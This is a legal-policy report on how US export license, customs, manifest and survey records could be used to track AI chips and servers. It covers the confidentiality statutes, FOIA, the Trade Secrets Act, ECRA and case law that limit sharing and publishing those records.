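# Legal barriers to using trade, licensing and statistical records to monitor AI compute

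## What the records are and what a compute monitor would do with them

AI compute means the specialized chips and servers that train and run AI models. The United States government learns a good deal about where this equipment goes from export license applications, import declarations, airline cargo lists and business surveys. Officials collect these records to decide license applications, charge duties and compile statistics. The laws governing each collection limit who may see the records and for what purpose, and those limits apply to anyone who wants to use the records to track AI compute.

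Most of the interest in tracking comes from export controls. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of controlled goods, has tightened its restrictions on advanced chips bound for China, and smugglers have moved chips through third countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), Malaysia's government was by then investigating alleged re-exports and planned to notify 117 approved data center projects of the US requirements. Two weeks later its trade minister told parliament that his officials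 lacked proper records of the chip customers. Malaysia has asked Washington for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). US agencies probably have many of the names on file, but whether they may share them depends on which file the names come from.

The term "compute monitor" covers anyone who tracks the amount and location of AI compute, from a customs investigator to an academic.

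### Five kinds of record

The license application is the most detailed of these records. The exporter files it with the Bureau of Industry and Security through an online system, SNAP-R. The instructions are in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748* of the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. They require the names and addresses of the purchaser, any intermediary who handles the goods on the way, the "ultimate consignee" who receives them, and the end user if that is someone else, as well as the model number, quantity and price. A bank or freight forwarder cannot be listed as the ultimate consignee, and the applicant must describe the end use specifically ("research" is too vague).

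Under the rules as of August 2026, license applications for AI chips had extra requirements. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* lists a purchase order and the total processing performance (TPP) of the goods, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operations. BIS generally capped the licensed quantity at the number on the order. The November rule amended Part 748, so these details may have changed. License applications don't cover sales that need no license, and they don't record what happens after approval.

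The export declaration, formally called Electronic Export Information (EEI), comes closer to recording a shipment. The exporter or its agent files it for goods leaving the country. The Census Bureau collects it, and BIS and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have access to it. The fields in eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements* include a ten-digit commodity code, a description, quantity, value, the consignee's name and address, and the country of ultimate destination. For controlled goods, the declaration also includes the Export Control Classification Number, which shows where they fall on the US control list, and any license number.

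Exporters report the destination and consignee as known at the time of export, which is the weak point of these records. If the foreign buyer is a reseller and the exporter does not know the end user, the exporter lists the reseller as the ultimate consignee. A separate field classifies consignees as direct consumers, government entities, resellers or "other/unknown", so a monitor could at least identify the resellers. The regulation also tells exporters to take special care before naming any of eight places, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as the final destination, because goods often travel onward from there. Malaysia is not on that list, though Senator Tom Cotton (2025), in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, called it a high-risk transshipment point for chips.

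The importer or its agent files an import entry, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) Form 7501, within ten working days. CBP's *Supporting Statement Entry Summary* (2025) estimates that there will be about 23 million electronic formal entries a year. CBP supplies the data to the Census Bureau for trade statistics. The entry gives the tariff number, net quantity, value and country of origin. Under the customs regulations in the eCFR, it also identifies the importer and the ultimate consignee by number. A tariff number covers a class of goods, so one for data-processing machines can include servers with and without AI chips. The entry does not change if the goods are later sold or re-exported.

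Cargo manifests come from carriers. An airline bringing freight from Asia must send its data to CBP at least four hours before landing, though a broker or forwarder may send part of it. eCFR's *Electronic information for air cargo required in advance of arrival* requires the shipper's and consignee's names and addresses, a precise description or a six-digit tariff code, the number of packages and the weight. There is no field for value. The quantity is a count of the smallest outer packages, which may not equal the number of servers. For a consolidated shipment, the master waybill can read "Consolidation", so a monitor would need the house waybills underneath it to identify the goods. CBP also takes some of the same data earlier for security screening, and a notice from its Cargo Systems Messaging Service announced enhanced screening rules from November 21, 2025.

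The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis survey companies about sales, inventories and capital spending, and each agency keeps the answers to its own surveys. Surveys can cover equipment that a company bought domestically and has already installed, which trade records cannot. But the questions are mostly about dollar amounts in broad categories, the respondents are in the United States, and the results arrive long after the purchases. A company could report a billion dollars of computer equipment without revealing how many AI chips it owns or where it keeps them.

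### Where the coverage fails

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. A shipment that goes directly from Taiwan to a third country may therefore generate no US import entry, manifest or export declaration. A license file may still exist, because US export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule keeps that provision's worldwide scope. The license application form has a "Reexport" box for goods already outside the country.

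Since November 19, 2026, a direct shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia has required a US license unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Before then, the same shipment to an ordinary Malaysian buyer could have left no US record. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had set a worldwide license requirement, but BIS never enforced it. The license files also omit shipments to the excluded American companies, so BIS requires exporters to report those transactions instead.

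An approved license does not prove delivery either. It sets a maximum quantity, and the holder may ship fewer chips or none. The purchase order behind the application may also depend on approval. For goods that leave from a US port, a monitor can add up the export declarations that cite the license number to see how much of the allowance the exporter has used. Shipments from Taiwan have no such declarations, so BIS would have to rely on reports from the license holder or on its power to inspect after shipment.

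All five records describe equipment and its owners, and none routinely identifies the people who rent it. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that exclusion by requiring a license when the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Rentals below that level, or to companies from elsewhere, still do not appear in the license files.

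### Publication, sharing and purpose

A confidentiality law can stop an agency from publishing a record, stop it from passing the record to another agency, or let others have the record but forbid them to use it for a new purpose. Each restriction needs a different remedy, so a monitor who confuses them will ask for the wrong one.

Access to an export declaration depends on who wants it and for what purpose. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, federal agencies may use the declaration for export control, criminal investigation and statistics, but the public may not see it unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release serves the national interest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Confidentiality of Your Electronic Export Information (EEI)* lists the Internal Revenue Service, along with foreign governments, among those who may not view it. Although the Internal Revenue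 Service is a federal agency, it is excluded because the regulation treats tax collection as a "nonofficial" use of the declaration.

Sharing can fail even when two agencies want the same fact about the same goods. The Commerce Department asks importers of steel and aluminum where the metal was first melted or smelted, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) needed the answers to enforce import quotas. CBP explained that Commerce's statutes and regulations "do not provide for the sharing of this information with CBP", so it put the question on its own form, and importers now answer it twice. A compute monitor that has authority to collect data but no access to an existing file might also find it quicker to ask for the information itself than to get the law changed.

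The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) governs the release of federal agency records to the public. Almost anyone may request a record without giving a reason. The agency ordinarily has twenty working days to decide, and a dissatisfied requester can appeal and then sue. The agency may refuse if the record falls under one of nine exemptions, two of which often come up with trade data. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute bars from disclosure. One such statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), whose *Enforcement* section in the U.S. Code restricts disclosure of license records, subject to a national-interest exception. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. FOIA does not apply to Congress or govern what one agency may give another, so a refusal under FOIA does not determine whether a second agency could have the same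 file.

### Who would use the records

An export-enforcement agency, above all BIS, needs names and addresses, and a national total is of little use to it. Its investigators would compare licenses with declarations, look for a buyer whose orders exceed what its building could power, and choose which data centers to visit.

Other federal units want the records for analysis. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It evaluates American and foreign AI models for capabilities and security risks, and works with developers through voluntary agreements. It does not license exports. CAISI might want to know how many chips a foreign developer can use, because that affects which models the developer could train next. It would need data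 on particular companies, but not necessarily the prices they paid or the names of their freight forwarders.

A statistical agency would use the same files to produce totals, such as the value of AI servers that American companies install in a year. The agency works for a statistical purpose, meaning that it describes groups without identifying or acting on any one respondent. It still needs company names internally to match records and remove duplicates.

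A congressional committee is interested in the conduct of BIS. Its members may ask why the bureau approved a particular sale, or whether approvals for one country rose after a policy change. They would need more than aggregate figures to answer the first question.

Outside forecasting groups have the weakest claim to the records, but they also need the least detail. A group that estimates the world's stock of AI chips could do most of its work with counts by chip type, country and quarter. It depends on FOIA requests, official statistics and company disclosures. Some ocean manifest data is also public, but it is of little help in tracking servers shipped by air.

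### An invented example: 500 servers

In a fictional example, an American company buys 500 servers in Taiwan, each holding eight AI chips, or 4,000 in all. It flies them to Los Angeles, enters them through customs for ordinary consumption and stores them in a warehouse. A data center operator headquartered in Malaysia, with no American parent, orders all 500 at $300,000 each, or $150 million. The sale is after November 19, 2026, so the seller applies for a license. BIS approves it, and the seller flies the servers to Malaysia. Each server travels in its own crate and weighs 170 kilograms packed, so the shipment weighs 85 tonnes. At 15,800 TPP per chip, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, it totals about 63 million TPP.

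| Record | Who files it, and with whom | What it shows about the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Advance screening data and inbound air manifest | Airline, forwarder or broker, with CBP | Taiwanese supplier, American importer, 500 packages, 85 tonnes |
| Import entry | Importer or its agent, with CBP; data also go to the Census Bureau | Tariff number, 500 units, import value, country of origin |
| License application, purchase order and license | Seller, with BIS, which issues the license | Model, 500 units, $150 million, buyer, end user and end use |
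| Export declaration | Seller or its agent, with the Census Bureau; CBP and BIS have access | 500 units, value, license number, consignee, Malaysia as destination |
| Outbound air manifest | Airline, with CBP | Packages, weight and flight |
| Malaysian import declaration | Buyer or its agent, with Malaysian customs | Arrival in Malaysia |
| Survey answer, if the seller is in the sample | Seller, with the Census Bureau | A share of the year's total sales, with no separate line for the servers |

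BIS could add an eighth record by inspecting the data center. Without an inspection, its best evidence of delivery is a match between the license and the export declaration, which both carry the license number.

The export record is less reliably linked to the import entry. An exporter must cite the entry number when foreign goods leave a bonded warehouse or a foreign-trade zone, but these servers were entered for consumption, so the seller may omit it. Someone with only the import entries would keep counting the 4,000 chips as part of the American stock after they had left the country.

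Small changes to the facts would change which records exist. If the seller had sent the servers directly from Taiwan, there would be no import entry, export declaration or US manifests, and the license file would be the only US record to name the buyer. If the buyer had been the subsidiary of an American cloud company, the exporter's report would have replaced the license application. If the Malaysian operator later rented a fifth of the machines to a Chinese company, the rental would cross the 12 million TPP threshold and the operator would need its own license, but if it never applied, no record in the table would reveal the rental.

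## Trade-secret law and the general rule on passing business records between agencies

To get a license, the seller of those 500 servers gave BIS its customer's name, the price and the quantity. Companies rarely let competitors see these details, and the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, protects such information in almost any federal file. The Act is a serious obstacle to publishing the records but a much smaller one to passing them between federal agencies, because another statute generally allows that.

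### What the Trade Secrets Act covers

The Act applies to federal officers and employees who disclose business information that they learned through their work. Besides trade secrets, it protects a company's processes and operations, its "confidential statistical data", and the amount or source of its income, profits, losses or expenditures. The $150 million price of the servers is income for the seller and an expenditure for the buyer, so both companies would have reason to object to its release.

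An employee who breaks the law faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses their job. In 1981 the maximum fine was $1,000. Congress has since replaced that figure with a reference to the general federal limits, which allow up to $100,000 for an offense of this grade. The U.S. Code section *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021) also covers some people outside the civil service, such as company employees on assignment to an agency, but not a journalist or researcher who receives the information.

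The Act forbids disclosure only "to any extent not authorized by law". An official with legal authority to release a chip maker's sales figures commits no crime, even if the company objects. Most disputes are therefore about what counts as authority.

### Chrysler v. Brown

The leading case began in May 1975, when the Defense Logistics Agency, which checked military contractors' employment practices, told Chrysler that outsiders had asked for its affirmative-action plan and an investigation report for a car plant in Delaware. The agency decided to disclose both documents over Chrysler's objection, and the company sued on the day they were due to be released.

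In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held unanimously that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. A company therefore can't stop a release by citing Exemption 4 alone. It needs another law that forbids the release, usually the Trade Secrets Act.

The government argued that the Trade Secrets Act was meant to stop leaks, so a release approved by the head of an agency could never violate it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because of the Act's history. Congress passed the original version in 1864 to restrain tax collectors, but in 1948 it merged that law with two others that also bound senior officials. One of those two covered a Commerce Department bureau and had let it use companies' confidential statistics only for the purpose for which they were supplied. The merged Act has no such limit, so an agency that lawfully holds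 a record can use it for a new purpose without violating the Act, though a more specific statute may forbid that use.

An agency's own regulation can authorize disclosure, but only if it has the force of law. The regulation must affect people's rights or obligations, Congress must have had that kind of regulation in mind when it granted the power behind it, and the agency must have followed the required procedure, which usually means publishing a proposal and taking comments. The Labor Department's disclosure rule affected companies' rights, but the statutes behind it dealt with job discrimination rather than public access to business data, and the department had issued the rule without asking for comments. The government also relied on the "housekeeping statute", which lets department heads make rules about the custody of their records. The Court held that this statute did not authorize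 the release of trade secrets.

The Commerce Secretary could therefore publish companies' AI chip purchases only if a statute, or a regulation properly made under one, allowed it. Announcing a policy of openness would not be enough.

Chrysler also wanted to sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. The Court refused, because the Act is a criminal law and Congress gave no sign of wanting private suits. It let the company sue under the Administrative Procedure Act instead, which has courts set aside agency decisions that are "not in accordance with law", including releases that violate the Trade Secrets Act. Lawyers call such a case a "reverse-FOIA" suit, since the company is trying to keep a record closed. The judge ordinarily reviews the agency's reasons and its file rather than trying the facts afresh.

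### The 1981 opinion on export-control information

*Chrysler* concerned release to the public. Two years later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), an opinion on a question closer to compute monitoring. It addressed whether the Commerce Department could routinely give export-control information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The office interprets the law for the executive branch, and agencies treat its opinions as binding, but courts do not.

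Commerce had argued that the Trade Secrets Act barred the disclosure. The office disagreed, relying mainly on the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress had passed while the request was pending. One section of that Act, now 44 U.S.C. 3510, lets an agency share information it obtained through a "collection of information" with another agency if the disclosure is "not inconsistent with applicable law".

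The office first considered how Commerce had obtained the information. Section 3510 covers answers to identical questions, or records kept under identical requirements, when the government imposes those questions or requirements on ten or more people or companies outside the federal government. Standard license applications qualified, as did records that Commerce inspected at exporters' premises if its regulations required all exporters to keep them.

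It then asked whether any other law was inconsistent with sharing. According to the House committee's report on the 1980 Act, a law is inconsistent with sharing if it prohibits transfers between agencies or prohibits all disclosure outside the agency. A "mere prohibition on disclosure to the public" is inconsistent only if sharing would "inexorably lead" to a violation. That might happen if the receiving agency had to publish whatever it received.

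This test casts doubt on CBP's reason for asking steel importers a question that Commerce already asked. Under section 3510, CBP would have needed to identify a provision that forbade Commerce from sharing the answers, not just the absence of a sharing clause in Commerce's statutes.

Next the office applied the test to the confidentiality clause of the Export Administration Act of 1979. License information obtained after June 30, 1980 was the easy case, because the clause required Commerce to withhold it from "public disclosure". Older information was harder because it "shall not be published or disclosed" unless the Secretary found that withholding it was contrary to the national interest, and that wording could easily cover giving a file to the FBI. The office turned to the congressional debates of 1979, where members had worried about disclosure to competitors. Representative Dante Fascell,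 for example, objected that the forms required "names of customers and prices of goods". The office concluded that Congress meant to restrict only public disclosure of this information as well.

That is the weakest part of the opinion, because it uses floor speeches to narrow a broad phrase. The pre-1980 files hardly matter now, but a statute with similar wording could raise the same problem, and judges today give floor speeches less weight.

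Because the export law did not prohibit the transfer, section 3510 authorized it. That made the transfer "authorized by law", so the Trade Secrets Act did not bar it. The office noted that the Privacy Act might still restrict the sharing of records about individuals.

The receiving agency cannot then publish what it gets. Section 3510 of the U.S. Code (*Cooperation of agencies in making information available*) subjects its staff to the confidentiality rules and penalties that bind the agency that collected the information, and also to the rules that would apply if their own agency had collected it. If BIS gave another department a record under this section, an employee there who leaked the buyer's name could face the same prosecution as a BIS employee.

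### Information outside the Paperwork Reduction Act

Some of the most useful information about AI compute may come from tailored requests rather than a standard form. BIS might send three chip designers different questions, or demand documents from one company that it suspects of diversion. Section 3510 generally does not cover a tailored request to fewer than ten companies, and the Paperwork Reduction Act also excludes investigations of particular companies. However, a request can fall under the Act even if few companies have to respond, because the White House budget office's regulations treat a requirement in a rule of general application as reaching ten or more people.

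The office treated this kind of information separately in 1981. It said agencies could share any record that FOIA would open to the public. It was less certain about confidential records. Congress had expressly authorized agencies to share information they collected on forms, which might imply that sharing other information required separate authorization. The Trade Secrets Act might also require such authorization.

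The office considered a general authorization sufficient, whether it came from a subpoena, a request from a congressional committee acting within its jurisdiction, a regulation with the force of law, or the necessary implication of a statute. The Department of Justice did not decide whether Commerce needed such an authorization, because the 1979 export law offered another route. The Secretary could make a national interest determination, a formal finding that withholding the information would be contrary to the national interest. The office reasoned that because such a finding could open records to the public, it could also open them to a few agencies. The Secretary could make it for a whole class of records, and the President could order the Secretary to do so, as President Carter had done.

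### What has changed since 1981

Congress rewrote the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1995, and the U.S. Code's *Cooperation of agencies in making information available* (1996) dates the present section 3510 from that law. The rewrite changed the wording slightly but kept the ten-person threshold, the exception for inconsistent laws and the inherited duties. The Export Control Reform Act made a bigger change in 2018 by replacing the confidentiality clause that the office had interpreted. The new Act has its own sharing clause, so the 1981 opinion no longer settles what BIS may do with license files, though its method still applies to other business records.

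Later opinions from the same office mostly favor sharing. The Department of Justice's *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984* (1985) concerned confidential filings by shipping companies, which the Federal Maritime Commission wanted to show to the State and Transportation departments. Although the statute provided that the filings "may not be made public", the office allowed the transfer, relying on a general presumption that federal agencies may share information freely. It argued that, because the President controls information within the executive branch, Congress can restrict sharing for official purposes only through legislation that "leaves no doubt" about its intent.

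This argument goes further than the 1981 opinion, and it calls for caution because it concerns presidential power and comes from the President's own lawyers. A federal appeals court had also just held, in *Mattox v. FTC* (1985), that identical wording in a merger statute barred disclosure to state attorneys general, even with a promise of secrecy. The office conceded that the decision might also bar sharing among federal agencies, but declined to extend it to the Shipping Act. Section 3510 covers only federal agencies, so a state that wanted data on chip purchases would need another authority.

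The 1985 opinion also recognizes an agency's right to refuse. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers had a policy of keeping merger filings within the department, and the office considered that policy valid until someone with higher authority changed it. Under section 3510, an agency likewise "may" share information, so it can refuse a monitor that meets every legal condition. The section does let the director of the White House budget office order a transfer, but again only if no other law forbids it.

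The Department of Justice's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) addresses a case in which section 3510 did not apply. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted to share their confidential data with other financial regulators, but it had collected the data from only two companies, and section 3510 requires at least ten. The department found authority for the sharing in statutory provisions that let the regulator use other agencies' staff and services, reasoning that Congress must have expected such cooperation to involve some exchange of information. It also rejected the idea that section 3510, by authorizing some transfers, implicitly forbids the rest. That conclusion removes much of the doubt left in 1981.

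The office still did not decide whether the Trade Secrets Act applies at all to transfers within government. The Act forbids disclosure "in any manner", which covers such transfers if read literally. But in *Emerson Electric v. Schlesinger* (1979) a federal appeals court seriously doubted that the Act applies to them, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor later expressed a similar view in a separate opinion. In *Shell Oil v. Department of Energy* (1979) another court assumed that the Act applied but found that energy legislation authorized the sharing. These opinions favor sharing, though the *Emerson* court did not need to resolve its doubt because it also found statutory authority for the transfer. An agency that wants to be safe will still identify a statute that supports the transfer.

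The presumption also gives way when a statute names the permitted recipients. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Confidential Business Records* advised that the highway safety agency could not give car makers' confidential records to the Federal Trade Commission for an investigation of deceptive practices. The vehicle safety law limited disclosure to agencies that enforced the relevant part of the law, unless the Trade Secrets Act allowed more. An executive order on reducing paperwork did not authorize the disclosure either. Drafters of a compute reporting law should therefore be careful with any list of permitted recipients, because an agency left off the list may be unable to get the data later.

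### Release to the public

FOIA's Exemption 4 treats trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information as separate categories. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, which covers the law up to the end of 2022, the leading appeals court limits "trade secret" to plans, formulas, processes and devices used in making goods. That definition would include a chip fabrication method but not a list of chip buyers, so a company that wanted to protect its buyer list would rely on the second category.

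For decades, most courts also required proof that releasing such information was likely either to cause the company substantial competitive harm or to impair the government's ability to gather information. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in a case about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department for the name and address of every store in the program and the yearly amount each redeemed from 2005 to 2010. The department released the names and addresses but withheld the amounts. A trial judge found that the amounts could help competitors, though not enough to cause substantial harm, and ordered their release. The department chose not to appeal but alerted the retailers, and their trade association took over the case.

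In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the harm test had no basis in the statute. Information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The stores met both conditions even though the figures were by then about nine years old or more, so age alone does not make a record subject to disclosure.

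The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Under later Justice Department guidance, described in Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, it usually is not. Privately held information stays confidential if the government did not indicate, expressly or implicitly, that it would publish the information when it received it. An agency that plans to publish data from a new compute survey should therefore say so on the survey form.

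Harm still matters under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which stops agencies from withholding a record unless they foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or unless another law prohibits release. Courts have disagreed about what this requires under Exemption 4. But 1985 Department of Justice guidance describes the Trade Secrets Act as covering the same sort of information as Exemption 4. If that is right, a company can argue that the Act already prohibits release, so the agency does not need to foresee harm.

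Executive Order 12600, signed by President Reagan in 1987, requires agencies, with some exceptions, to notify a company when a FOIA request seeks information it has marked as confidential, and to consider its objections before releasing the information. This process can delay release for years even when the companies lose. In 2022 the Labor Department published a notice about a request for federal contractors' workforce reports, and many contractors objected. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Orders Release of Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports* describes the appeals court's July 2025 decision that the reports fell outside Exemption 4. The parties then agreed on release dates beginning in February 2026, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026). By then the data was six to ten years old, and chip counts of that age would be of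 little use for estimating current AI capacity.

### The constitutional property claim

A company can also argue that disclosure takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides. The agency could publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

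The result depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the pesticide statute expressly guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years, or using it to help a competitor, could be a taking. From 1978 the statute set out how the agency would use and disclose applicants' data, and Monsanto could not reasonably expect more protection than that. For data submitted before 1972, the company relied on the Trade Secrets Act, but the majority held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality. O'Connor disagreed about public disclosure, but she wrote of use within government that the Act "most likely does not extend to such uses". The Department of Justice quoted that passage in 1999.

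State property law often defines trade secrets more broadly than FOIA does, so a customer list could be property even though it is not a "trade secret" under Exemption 4. A chip maker that filed its list under a statutory promise of confidentiality would have a reasonable claim if the government published it. But the normal remedy is money, because under *Monsanto* a company cannot block a lawful disclosure when it can sue for compensation afterward.

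For future filings, Congress could weaken the claim by announcing in advance what it will publish. This would probably work better for export licenses than for a compulsory survey of installed chips, because a license applicant receives permission to export in return for the information, much as Monsanto received a registration, while a survey respondent receives nothing. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell ordinary goods, in that case raisins, as a special benefit for which the government could demand property.

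Sharing inside government is harder to challenge as a taking, because the information stays secret and keeps its commercial value. A company might still have a claim under *Monsanto* if an agency uses its secrets to benefit a competitor, but counting chips for national security purposes would not normally involve such use.

### Names, volumes, prices and sites

A company can rely on Exemption 3 when a record has its own confidentiality statute, as license applications do. For other records, its claim under Exemption 4 depends partly on which facts the requester wants.

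Prices are among the easiest business details to protect. The guide cites a ruling that information about the prices, quantities and reserves of oil and gas leases is "obviously commercial", and the same reasoning applies to a negotiated price per server. A published list price is different because the company has already made it public.

Sales volumes are nearly as safe from disclosure. The amounts in *Argus Leader* were a form of sales data, and Gorsuch cited a 1965 Senate report that listed "business sales statistics" and "customer lists" among the information Exemption 4 protects. The number of chips that one company sold to one customer would easily qualify. A national total is harder to withhold, unless one seller is so dominant that the total reveals its sales.

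Customer lists have the same support. In a case involving the Export-Import Bank, a court found that insurance applications describing exporters' goods and customers were commercial or financial. A single name can be harder to protect. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had not adequately explained how some contractors' names were commercial in themselves, and that harm from releasing them was not enough. A seller will also struggle to claim that a data center operator's name is private if the operator has announced its order in a press release.

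Companies' claims to confidentiality are usually weakest for the locations of their sites. The Agriculture Department released the stores' addresses without contesting the request, and a large data center is hard to hide from its neighbors or the local planning office. But an address combined with other facts can reveal something private. In 2021 a court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to withhold the names and locations of oil refineries that had sought an exemption from fuel rules, because the refineries had a business interest in keeping their applications private. A cloud company could make a similar argument about a record that links a known building to an undisclosed chip order, and a stronger argument about the number of chips in the building.

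These differences hardly matter when another federal agency asks for the records. Section 3510 has no exception for sensitive prices, and it allows an agency to share a customer list just as it allows it to share an address. The company has no general right to notice of the transfer, so it may not learn of it in time to sue. If it does sue, showing commercial harm will not be enough. It would have a stronger case if it argued that the agency collected the information outside section 3510 and has no other authority to share it, or that a specific statute limits who can receive it.

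The company's more practical argument is that every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, but that risk does not make a transfer unlawful. The Senate's version of the 1980 Act would have made an exception for transfers that conflicted with agency policy, but senators removed that language on the floor. An agency that depends on companies' cooperation may still find the argument persuasive, and it is free to refuse unless the budget office or the President orders the transfer.

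## Export license records under the Export Control Reform Act

Section 3510 does not permit a transfer that another law forbids, so a monitor seeking export license files must first look to section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which governs them. Section 1761(h) bars nearly all public access to the files. It requires enforcement agencies to share them with one another and allows other agencies to receive them "on a case-by-case basis". Whether a unit outside enforcement could receive license data regularly depends largely on what that phrase means.

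### What BIS must withhold from the public

Paragraph (1) allows BIS to withhold information only if a statute permits it, but makes an exception for most of what BIS holds. In the U.S. Code, the exception covers information connected with license applications, recordkeeping and reporting requirements, enforcement, and "other operations" under the Act. The listed examples include the license itself, BIS's decision on the application, rulings on how a product is classified, and evidence from investigations. BIS must withhold all of this information unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest.

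The Export Administration Act of 1979 protected less information than the 2018 Act does. For records obtained after June 1980, it covered information obtained to consider license applications or "concerning" them (the clause is reproduced in ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)*). That clause probably didn't cover a report about a sale that needed no license, though Exemption 4 might still have protected it. The 2018 Act gives a required report the same protection as a license application.

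ECRA sets no criteria for the Secretary's finding and does not require the Secretary to hear from the company first. A company that objected to a release would also have trouble suing, because ECRA exempts officials' functions under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Chrysler relied on. The company might still have a constitutional claim, such as one for taking its property. People who request records under FOIA can still sue, because the exemption does not extend to FOIA.

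### Lessner and Wisconsin Project

In March 1985, Richard Lessner asked the Commerce Department for a list of the American companies and individuals licensed to export to the Soviet Union. He did not ask for prices or quantities, and he expressly excluded export declarations. Commerce refused, and a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the refusal under Exemption 3 in *Richard Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987).

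Lessner argued that the 1979 Act protected license applications but not the licenses that BIS's predecessor had granted. The judges found that members of Congress had used the two terms interchangeably, and reasoned that a company needs secrecy as much after approval as before it. Lessner also argued that the "national interest" test gave Commerce too much discretion for Exemption 3 to apply. The judges answered that secrecy was the default and that Commerce could disclose records only in the national interest. They thought Congress had wanted a "bright-line rule" so that courts would not have to weigh the harm from each disclosure. A requester therefore cannot win by showing that disclosing a particular buyer's name would be harmless.

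ECRA strengthens the government's position by naming licenses as well as applications and by citing Exemption 3 by its section number, which FOIA has required of new secrecy statutes since 2009. The drafting is clumsy, because it says the records are not "subject to disclosure under" a provision that permits withholding, but a court is unlikely to read that as requiring disclosure. Lessner argued that the earlier clause covered nearly everything Commerce collected, and the judges replied with examples of data outside it, such as reports on foreign boycotts. ECRA's phrase "other operations" leaves few such examples, which makes his argument stronger now, but the express citation to Exemption 3 probably matters more.

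In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington also ruled for the government. The plaintiff, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, had requested information from export license applications. The 1979 Act had lapsed in 1994, and the President had kept the controls in place under emergency powers, so the group argued that no statute in force protected the records. The court disagreed, relying partly on Congress's decision in 2000 to extend the Act. ECRA has no expiry date, so a requester could not make this argument now.

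In the 1979 debates, which the Ninth Circuit recounted, Representative Dan Quayle proposed a compromise that would have kept names and prices secret but released the type of goods, quantity, destination and end use six months after each license was issued. That information would have been useful to an outside forecasting group, but the House chose a stricter amendment. This history makes it hard to argue that BIS must release a license file once it has removed the names.

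BIS has a better case for choosing to publish totals. A House committee bill from the same year would have kept the details of each transaction secret, but Commerce could have kept publishing a daily list of approvals showing the type of commodity, the value and the destination country. A quarterly count of AI chips licensed to each country reveals less than that list did, unless one seller, which could well be Nvidia, accounts for nearly all of the total.

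### Enforcement agencies and license reviewers

Paragraph (3) governs information sharing within the government. Officials who administer export controls must pass information relevant to enforcement to the agencies responsible for it. The President must also ensure that those agencies consult regularly and exchange licensing and enforcement information "necessary to facilitate enforcement efforts". Officials may withhold information that would expose their sources and methods. CBP is an obvious recipient because it can stop shipments at the port, and regularly sharing this information with its export inspectors raises little legal difficulty. But CBP could not use this duty to obtain license prices for calculating import charges.

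BIS cannot use paragraph (3) to demand tax returns or data protected by section 9 of title 13, the law on census confidentiality. A company's tax return might show how many servers it is writing off, and its answer to a Census Bureau survey might show what it spent on them.

Executive Order 12981, issued in 1995, lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review any license application submitted to Commerce before BIS decides it. They ordinarily have 30 days from referral to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce considers the case, and a department that objects to the result can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the President. Intelligence officials contribute information but do not vote.

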